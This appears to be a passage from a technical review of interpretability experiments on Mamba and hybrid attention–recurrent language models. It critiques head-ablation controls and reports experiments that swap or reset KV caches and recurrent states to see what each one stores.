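The main measure is the loss on the first eight tokens after the start of a document, and a second measure does something similar for newlines. (The first version of the study describes the newline measure both as the loss on tokens after a newline and as the loss on predicting the newline itself. Anyone reproducing it should check the code.)

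Changing the step size of the same specialist heads in Mamba-2 moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing their output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Changing the step size therefore raised or lowered the average probability of the correct token by a factor of at most 1.17, while suppressing the output lowered it by a factor of 4.5 to nearly 1,500.

Jiang and Zhang selected these heads because their step sizes rise on boundary tokens. The heads are important, but the rise in step size accounts for little of their importance. Someone who only ablated the heads would probably have attributed the whole effect to the state sink.

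The comparison is somewhat unequal, because suppressing the output removes everything a head does, including work unrelated to boundaries, whereas changing the step size leaves most of the head working. The small effect of changing the step size is therefore good evidence that the model can do without these heads' boundary response, but weaker evidence about step sizes in general. The large effect of suppressing the output can't be attributed to the gate specifically, because setting the gate to zero removes the output whatever the recurrence has computed. An experimenter could begin to separate the gate's role from that of the head's output by leaving the recurrent output alone and giving the head gate values from another document.

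In Mamba-1, changing the step size does matter on tokens after the document start. For the zero setting, this is partly true by definition because that setting erases the memory of nearly a third of the channels, so the median results are needed as well.

Suppressing the output of the Mamba-1 specialists also raised the loss after the document start, by 3.76 nats more than suppressing random sets of the same size did in the 130-million-parameter model, and by 2.13 nats more in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Layer 0 alone accounted for nearly half of the effect in the smaller model and 13% in the larger one.

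Setting the gate's input to one instead of zero had a far larger effect, 26.6 nats above the random sets in the small model and 19.9 in the large one. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8 nats, so the intervention made the model assign high probability to wrong tokens, probably by forcing through outputs the gate normally suppresses. For this reason, and because the output gate isn't part of the selective state update, Jiang's first version seems wrong to take the result as confirmation that the effect runs through Mamba's selective mechanism.

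### Two controls for a retrieval test

To test whether the specialists matter for anything beyond boundaries, Jiang and Zhang gave the two largest models a retrieval task from the RULER benchmark, in which the model has to return one item hidden in 1,024 tokens of other text. Both models succeeded in all 30 cases before the specialists were ablated and in none afterward.

The first control ablated random sets with the same number of units, and accuracy stayed at 100% in both models. A second control took the non-specialist units in each layer with the largest average step-size input, ignoring its sign. They call this control magnitude-matched, and it separated the architectures:

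| Loss per answer token, in nats | Mamba-1 2.8B | Mamba-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| BOS specialists ablated | 8.67 | 9.70 |
| Random set of the same size ablated | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Magnitude-matched set ablated | 9.44 | 0.54 |

In Mamba-1, ablating non-specialist channels destroyed retrieval just as thoroughly. Being a BOS specialist therefore can't be what makes a channel necessary for the task, which would not have been clear from the random control alone. In Mamba-2, ablating the magnitude-matched heads left accuracy at 100%, but the loss showed some damage, with the typical probability of an answer token falling from 97% to 58%. The pattern was the same at 2,048 tokens.

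Jiang interprets the Mamba-1 result as a sign that several sufficient subsets of channels exist. But ablation tests whether channels are necessary, not whether they are sufficient. The result shows that two non-overlapping sets are both needed, which would also be true if they were two parts of a single mechanism.

A simpler explanation for the difference between the architectures is that the control may have picked nearly opposite kinds of unit in the two models. A strongly negative input to the softplus gives a step size close to zero. At the initial step sizes that Gu and Dao use, 0.001 to 0.1, the input including its bias lies between −6.9 and −2.3, so ranking by absolute value favors the channels with the smallest step sizes. These channels keep their old state for longest, so removing them is an obvious way to make a model forget a hidden item. Jiang reports that the recorded values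 in the Mamba-2 heads are mostly positive, so the same ranking would favor large step sizes there. Reporting the average step size of each control set would show whether the two controls differed in this way.

A control that removes an output of the same size as the ablation does would be more informative for both models. It would also account for the normalization in Mamba-2, unlike a control matched on step-size inputs.

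### A second set of heads

To test whether the located heads are the only ones, Jiang and Zhang used a different criterion to choose a second set of 254 heads in the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2. The two sets share 13 heads, about what chance would predict for two sets of that size (254²/5,120 ≈ 12.6).

They then zeroed the gates of each set, of the shared heads, and of each set without the shared heads. The table shows how much more each ablation raised the WikiText-2 loss, in nats, than ablating random sets of the same size did.

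| Heads ablated | Number | After document start | Newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS specialists | 254 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Second set | 254 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Shared by both | 13 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Only in the specialists | 241 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Only in the second set | 241 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

Either set could have been mistaken for the full set of heads that handle boundaries. Intervening on the 13 shared heads does far more damage per head, about 0.26 nats each on newlines compared with 0.03 for the heads found only among the specialists. But even without the shared heads, the remaining specialists still have almost the full effect on newlines. The rest of the second set also has an effect on newlines, but the study can't distinguish its effect after the document start from zero.

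The pattern is reversed in the smaller 1.3-billion-parameter model. The specialists without the shared heads did less harm than random sets (−1.11 nats after the document start and −1.29 on newlines), and the rest of the second set did more (2.01 and 3.53). At least one remainder therefore matters at each size, but a researcher couldn't have used the results from one model to predict which remainder matters in the other.

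The effects of the parts don't add up to the effect of the whole. On newlines in the 2.7B model, the effects of the shared heads and the remaining specialists sum to 9.98 nats, compared with 6.79 for the full set. In the second set, the parts sum to 5.08 nats, compared with 7.34 for the whole. These sums are only approximate because each figure has its own random baseline, but the mismatch means the table can't be read as dividing the total effect among the heads.

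Dual heads show the same problem. Ablating all 1,810 of them in the 2.7B model lowered the newline loss by 0.87 nats, which suggests that they don't help. But when the specialists had already been ablated, ablating the dual heads raised the loss by 1.86 nats. The dual heads may partly compensate for the missing specialists. However, the two groups make up 40% of the model's heads, so general damage from removing both could also explain the increase.

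The first version of the study made a stronger claim about these groups, that dual heads detect boundaries and specialists act on them. It relied partly on the cosine between the heads' step-size inputs on document starts and on newlines, which was 0.89 for dual heads and 0.54 for specialists. After a reviewer objected, the revised version added comparison sets. Random heads matched for number and depth reached 0.86, and generalists reached 0.91, so the dual heads' high cosine is not unusual. The ablations are therefore the main evidence for the distinction.

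Work on transformers suggests that the problem is general. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible subsets grows so quickly with model size that some give nearly identical outputs, and a small difference in output doesn't change an answer that scores well above the alternatives. The Mamba-2 ablations couldn't support a claim this strong, because it requires each circuit to reproduce the behavior alone.

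### A procedure for testing uniqueness

An experimenter who has located some heads or channels can test them in the same way:

1. Choose a second set of the same size by a criterion that uses different information. If step-size responses picked the first set, the size of each head's output or an attribution score could pick the second.
2. Compare the overlap with chance. Two random sets of $n$ units out of $N$ share $n^2/N$ on average.
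3. Ablate each set, the shared units, each remainder, and both sets together.
4. Compare every ablation with random sets of its own size from the same layers. The 13 shared heads need random sets of 13, because sets of 254 would do more damage for reasons of size alone.
5. Add a control that removes an equally large output.
6. Repeat the main ablations with values from another prompt in place of zeros. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that zeroing and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons in pretrained transformers.
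7. Measure the loss on an unrelated task as well.

If only the shared units matter, both criteria have found the same important units, and the first claim can be narrowed to them. If the units unique to each set matter, neither set is complete. If ablating both sets together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, each set can partly compensate for the other, so ablating one alone understates its role.

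The last step guards against mistaking generally important units for specialized ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that ablating the components that recur in a task's circuits lowers accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size. But circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same MLP blocks, so this result doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. Ablating the BOS specialists raises the loss after document starts and on newlines, and retrieval fails without them. They could be specialized for boundaries, which retrieval somehow depends on, or they could be heads that the model needs for most things. Measuring the loss on ordinary words in the middle of a document would help distinguish these explanations.

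### How far the results carry

All the results except those of the retrieval test come from two collections of text, and some differ greatly between them. Zeroing the specialists' gates in the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 raised the newline loss by 7.32 nats on WikiText-2 but by only 1.64 on a sample of the Pile, a more varied collection. The top of the 1.5 to 7.3 range therefore depends on Wikipedia's formatting. The uniqueness test used only WikiText-2. Jiang and Zhang added that test and the comparison by site after registering their plan for the study.

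Their confidence intervals treat the chosen sets as fixed. They leave out the chance that 30 other documents or a slightly different threshold would have selected other heads, which can matter more than the uncertainty they do include. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the specialists' effect on newlines, relative to random sets, is 3.11 nats at a threshold of 0.5 and −1.70 at 0.4. Even at a fixed threshold, the same effect is 1.76 nats in the uniqueness test, with an interval of 1.29 to 2.25 that excludes 3.11. The specialist heads are the same in both cases, so the difference presumably comes from the random sets. Selecting units on half of the documents, testing them on the other half, and repeating this with many splits would give more realistic intervals.

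Jiang and Zhang urge researchers to re-audit earlier localizations, and the first version of their paper lists the fact-tracing study by Sharma and colleagues among them. That study is a poor candidate because it used a Mamba-1 model, where Jiang and Zhang did not find the same failure, and because it restored whole components in windows of layers without selecting channels. Endy and colleagues did include Mamba-2 in their knockouts, but their main experiments cut a link in every head of a layer at once, so they don't depend on a choice of heads. The retrieval heads in Llamba are a much better candidate, because Llamba uses Mamba-2 layers and the claim names three individual heads.

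## Swapping whole states in models that also have attention

The dispute over heads in Mamba-2 arises because experimenters have to choose which heads to patch. They can avoid this choice by replacing everything the model has carried over from earlier text. This reveals little in a pure Mamba model, because a model given another prompt's complete state continues that prompt. In a hybrid model, experimenters can replace only the KV cache or only the recurrent state, then use the model's answer to see what each one supplied.

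Afendulev and colleagues built two experiments on this idea. Their main models are Qwen3.5-4B, which stacks recurrent and attention layers one after another, and Falcon-H1-3B-Instruct, which runs attention and Mamba in parallel in each of its 32 blocks.

### Keeping one store and resetting the other

The simpler experiment, which they call split-prefill, goes as follows:

1. Cut a prompt into a context and a question, both inside a single user message.
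2. Run the model over the context alone and save the KV cache and the recurrent state.
3. Start from an empty memory and load both stores, only the KV cache, or only the state.
4. Run the model over the question and let it answer, always taking the most probable next token.

The question passes through every layer as usual, so its tokens still attend to one another and the recurrent layers still build up a state from them. Only the information from the context changes. Without a KV cache, the question's positions start at zero. Filling the missing context positions with zero keys would affect the result, because attention gives some weight even to a key of zeros.

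Four tasks each test one ability. In the two retrieval tasks, the model has to look up a word in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries or name the item at a given position in a list of 4 to 10. In the language task, it has to obey an instruction such as "answer only in French" when the question is in English. In the persona task, it has to answer a neutral question in the manner of one of 15 characters, such as a pirate or a samurai. A language classifier scores the language task, and a separate language model scores the persona task. Afendulev and colleagues used three random seeds, with 200 items per seed for each retrieval task, 450 for language and 225 for persona.

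| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both stores | KV cache only | State only | Falcon-H1-3B: both stores | KV cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| List position | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Language | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Persona | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

With the KV cache alone, the models keep 64% to 98% of their full retrieval accuracy but answer in the requested language only about 1% of the time. With the state alone, they answer in the requested language 70% to 79% of the time but retrieve nothing. The pattern is weaker for persona. Falcon's persona score with the state alone is nearly five times its score with the cache alone, but well under half its normal score.

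Neither model got a single item right out of 600 on the list task. This is surprising because a model that remembered only which words were on the list could name one at random and be right 10% to 25% of the time. The scoring may be part of the reason, since it compares only the first word of the answer with the right word, and would count a reply that there is no list as wrong. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed words would show whether the state makes the right word more likely than the others.

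Lack of room in the recurrent state doesn't explain this. By the sizes *LatentPort* lists for Qwen3.5-4B, the recurrent matrices hold about 12.6 million numbers, while the KV cache grows by 16,384 per token. The cache is therefore smaller than the matrices until the context reaches 768 tokens, which is far longer than a list of ten words.

The division between the state and the KV cache is less clear in the larger Falcon models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, persona scores slightly higher through the cache (0.29) than through the state (0.25). In the 34-billion-parameter model, tested with a single seed, the gap on persona is wider (0.33 against 0.18), but language scores higher through the state (0.41) than through the cache (0.25). Retrieval through the state is at or near zero in every model tested, including Kimi-Linear-48B, Olmo-Hybrid-7B and Jamba2-3B, which come from other families.

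### Crossing two contexts

The second experiment loads both stores, but from different contexts. Take two made-up contexts. Context A defines "lamp" as "copper" and asks for answers in French, while context B defines "lamp" as "velvet" and asks for German. The experimenter runs the model over each, saves all four stores, and then asks for the value of "lamp". If the KV cache supplies the value and the state sets the language, the answers should be:

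| KV cache from | State from | Value | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | copper | French |
| A | B | copper | German |
| B | A | velvet | French |
| B | B | velvet | German |

The middle rows test whether the state and the KV cache each influence the output. In the second row, the output would be "copper" in French if the state had no influence, and "velvet" in German if the KV cache had none.

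Both main models behaved as in the table. Qwen3.5-4B got both the value and the language right on all 300 items in each direction, and Falcon-H1-3B did so on 99%. The KV cache from context A still contains the instruction to answer in French, so the models could have followed it, but the state overrode it nearly every time.

Larger Falcon models again gave weaker results. Both properties matched the prediction on 87% to 89% of items in the 7B model and 71% to 72% in the 34B model. The value was always correct, so all the failures were in the language.

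### How much damage the reset does by itself

An empty state beside a full KV cache never occurs in normal use, since both stores start empty and fill up together as the model reads a text. Some of the losses in the reset experiment could therefore come from this unusual combination rather than from missing information. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge this and propose the swap as a solution, because both of its stores come from real contexts.

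In the reported results, Falcon-H1-3B gives the right dictionary value 64% of the time with an empty state, but essentially always with a state from another context, even though that context had a different dictionary. Qwen3.5-4B follows the language in its state 70% of the time with an empty KV cache and 100% of the time with a cache that contains a competing instruction. The swap experiment differs from the reset experiment in that it uses 6 languages instead of 18 and accepts the value anywhere in the answer. Still, gaps of 30 points or more suggest that much of the loss comes from the reset itself, so 64% and 70% are poor estimates of how much each store holds.

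The swap doesn't fully remove the objection. No single text would produce both a KV cache with a French instruction and a state with a German one. The two contexts also share a layout, so the state from B matches the cache from A except in the dictionary and the language. How the model would behave with a state from, say, the middle of a story is still an open question.

Hybrids also do much worse on ordinary text without their recurrent state. *LatentPort* gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model the memory of a smaller one and measured its loss on the next 64 tokens of a book. The loss was 3.25 nats per token with no memory of the book. A translated KV cache lowered it to 3.12, and adding the recurrent state lowered it to 2.37. When the model read the text itself, the loss was 2.16, so the cache alone gave about an eighth of the benefit of reading. Here, too, leaving out the state put the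 recurrent layers into an unusual starting condition, and *LatentPort* doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the missing information. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* reports a similar result for Kimi-Linear. Zeroing the recurrent states increased the divergence between the model's predictions and its normal ones from 0.082 to 0.344. For comparison, rounding the model's own states to 16 bits produced a divergence of 0.045.

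### Recognizing words that were never there

Even if the state can't return a word from a list, it might still contain information about whether a word was on it. Afendulev and colleagues tested this with lists from a classic experiment on human memory. The context contains "bed, rest, pillow, dream, blanket" and similar words, but not "sleep", and the question is whether the exact word "sleep" was in the list.

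Qwen3.5-4B never made this error with both the recurrent state and the KV cache, or with the KV cache alone. With the KV cache alone, however, it recognized only 71% of the words that were on a list. The next table shows how often each model answered yes with only the recurrent state.

| Model, state only | Related word, absent | Unrelated word, absent | Word present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
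| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (one seed) | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

The results on unrelated words show that the models weren't just accepting every word. Falcon-H1-7B is a doubtful case because, with only the KV cache, it also accepted 56% of the unrelated words.

Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state preserves the semantic field of the words rather than their identities. The last column suggests a slightly weaker claim, because four of the five models answered yes more often for a word that was present than for a related word that wasn't, by 27 points in Falcon-H1-3B. The state may therefore keep some trace of the word itself. But adding "sleep" to a list also makes the list more about sleep, which could raise the rate even if the state keeps no trace of the word.

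In a related test with compound words, the list contained "sunflower" and "moonlight", and the question was about "sunlight". With the state alone, Qwen3.5-4B answered yes 32% of the time. It answered yes 18% of the time when the list contained only the first part of the compound, 5% when it contained only the second, and 10% when it contained neither. The two parts together therefore had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and the same was true for Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-3B. Qwen3.5-27B did not show this effect, answering yes 52% of the time with both parts and 50% and 52% with only one.

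These results fit a store that adds together the contributions of many tokens. A question about "sleep" can strongly match a sum of "bed", "pillow" and "dream", but the sum doesn't show which words went into it. The results don't prove this account, because nobody examined the contents of the states. The model's yes-or-no answers also depend on how strong a match it requires, and that threshold may shift when the KV cache is missing.

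### What a store causes and what it contains

The KV cache plainly contains the language instruction. When asked "What is your language for answer?" with only the KV cache, Qwen3.5-9B gave the right language by its English name in 90% of cases ("French"), while its ordinary answers almost never used that language. With only the state, it gave the name in the language itself ("Français") in 95% of cases. A failure to act on an instruction is thus no evidence that the instruction is missing from a store. (Falcon-H1-3B doesn't show the second half of this pattern. With only the state, it named the language in that language 10% of the time.)

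The same caution applies to retrieval. A score of zero means the model doesn't retrieve the value from the state in this situation, but the state may still contain it. Wang and Reid's lens recovered earlier words directly from the states of pure Mamba models, but nobody seems to have tried it on a hybrid's state after the model has read such a dictionary. Afendulev and colleagues make claims only about what each store causes and leave reading the stores to later work.

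The swap also doesn't show which layers computed the swapped information. All but the first few recurrent layers read a residual stream that already includes attention output, so the state from context B depends on attention too. An attention layer may have picked out "answer only in German" and passed it upward for a recurrent layer to store. The KV cache depends on the recurrent layers in the same way.

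In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) tested whether RecurrentGemma-2B, an older hybrid, could find one fact hidden in a long text. They set all attention weights to zero while the model read the text, then restored attention while it wrote the answer. The model found the fact 68.8% of the time, compared with 50.3% when they left attention on throughout. Its attention layers could therefore look up keys and values that the rest of the network had prepared without attention. When they hid only the fact's tokens while the model wrote its answer, the score fell to 3.7%.

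### Removing components instead of stores

A cruder way to compare the attention and recurrent parts of a hybrid model is to switch one off completely. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Functional Component Ablation Reveals Specialization Patterns in Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, did this in Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B. They skipped whole layers in Qwen, including the MLPs, and zeroed the output of either the attention or the Mamba-2 path in every Falcon block. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on Wikipedia text.

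| | Intact | Recurrent part removed | Attention removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 268,337 | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 295 | 17.7 |

Removing either part lowered MMLU scores nearly to chance, so both models need both parts. But we can't tell from accuracy what each part does, because removing the same number of randomly chosen layers lowered the average over five benchmarks just as much.

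For perplexity, the Falcon comparison is fairer because each path appears in all 36 blocks. In Qwen, removing the recurrent part takes out 18 layers, including layer 0, while removing attention takes out 6. Layer 0 has a large effect on perplexity. When Borobia and colleagues removed five random sets of six layers, the one set that contained layer 0 gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, which is less damage than removing the attention layers did. Borobia and colleagues inferred that attention is far more redundant than an arbitrary set of layers, but they based this on the average of all five sets, 41,154, which is high only because of the set containing layer 0.

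Layer 0's contribution may have little to do with memory. Zeng and colleagues found that removing the recurrent operation from that layer alone destroyed retrieval in the same Qwen3.5-0.8B. But in Qwen3.5-9B, they replaced the whole first block of three recurrent layers with a linear map that treats each token separately, and the model still retrieved perfectly. Those layers are therefore essential to retrieval because of what they do to single tokens. They also do other things, since replacing them raised the model's perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7.

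Component removal and store replacement therefore test different things. Removing a component disables it at every token, including those in the question, and pushes all later layers out of their normal range. Resetting a store erases only what the component had kept, while the component itself continues to run. The first version of Borobia and colleagues' study called the recurrent part the "primary language modeling backbone". The June revision, retitled *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), limits the claim to next-token likelihood under the interventions they tested. It adds that the prompts were short and that a model trained without the component might do much better.

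### Whether training divided the work

Pure Mamba models retrieve names and hidden items from their context, so the zeros in hybrids can't apply to recurrent states in general.

A likely explanation is that attention in a hybrid can copy a word exactly from early in training, so the recurrent layers benefit little from learning to do the same. Michalak and Abreu draw this conclusion from RecurrentGemma and Jamba, where retrieval fell to 0% when they removed all attention during the answer. Repeating the context and the question, which helps pure recurrent models, didn't restore it. But removing all attention also disturbed the input to the recurrent layers from then on. Afendulev and colleagues' experiment supports the explanation better because attention still works within the question.

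*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* creates the division partly by design, keeping the 20 attention heads of a Llama model that mattered most for retrieval and converting the other 492 into recurrent heads. After training, 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of the 492 recurrent heads. This shows that training maintains an existing division of work, but it is weaker evidence that training would create one.

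The more direct test is to remove the attention route during training. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) trained a four-layer hybrid on strings of 24 bits and cleared its attention window every 24 tokens, so that anything from earlier strings had to come through the recurrent state. The model had to apply a simple rule to each string several times and report the first bit of the result. It did better than guessing, but accuracy fell quickly as the number of steps rose. Each further step makes the answer depend on more bits and requires more computation, so accuracy could fall even if the state still held all the bits. The same experiment still needs to be run with a plain dictionary lookup in a large hybrid. If its recurrent state then supported retrieval, the zeros would be a product of training.

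### Layers, heads and tokens

Swapping the whole recurrent state removes the need to choose which units to swap, but it doesn't show which ones matter. When the language follows the swapped state, the relevant difference could be in any head of any of Qwen3.5-4B's 24 recurrent layers, and it could have entered at any token in the context.

Afendulev and colleagues narrowed this down a little by keeping either the KV cache or the recurrent states only in the lower half of Qwen3.5-4B's layers. Retrieval still worked with the full KV cache and half of the recurrent states, but not with all the recurrent states and half of the KV cache. Language following needed all the recurrent states. The retrieval result agrees with Zeng and colleagues, who found that the attention layers that look up the answer in the same model are layers 19, 23 and 27, all in the upper half.

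Zeng and colleagues also swapped states one block at a time, where a block is the three recurrent layers between two attention layers. Their two prompts contain the same dictionary of eight entries but ask about different keys. They ran Qwen3.5-9B on both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the states of layers 16 to 18 from one run into the other, and then gave the model the last token of the prompt whose run had received the copied states. In 99% of cases the model answered the question from the other prompt. Copying the states of the first block or of the block just below layers 16 to 18 never had this effect. Neither did replacing the input to layers 16 to 18 at the last token without changing their states.

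The two swaps happen at different moments, which can explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that values follow the KV cache. Afendulev and colleagues make the swap before the question, when the state can't yet contain the key that the question will name. Zeng and colleagues make it after the key, and their shared dictionary puts both possible values in the cache. Together the results suggest that the state holds which entry to look up and the KV cache holds the entry. In further support of this, attention layer 19 picked the right entry on only about half of the prompts when its query was computed without layers 16 to 18, while computing its attention keys without those layers changed almost nothing.

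Swapping single layers can miss such an effect. When Zeng and colleagues transplanted the output of layers 16 to 18 at the last token, they redirected 99% of answers, but transplanting any one of the three layers redirected none. In Granite4.0-1B, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, transplanting one layer from a block of nine redirected 93%. In Qwen3.5-27B, even a whole block wasn't enough, but transplanting several together redirected 98%. Removing the block from Qwen3.5-9B left accuracy at 100%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the block's role, although the preference for the right value over a wrong one fell by about half.

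No comparable search exists for the language instruction. An experimenter could repeat Afendulev and colleagues' swap with one block of states at a time, then with growing groups of blocks, using contexts that differ only in the language they request. They could also move the cut forward through the context to find the token at which the swap starts to change the answer's language. This would show only the earliest point at which the instruction enters the states, because the attention layers can read it again at every later token and the recurrent layers above them can then write it into their states again.
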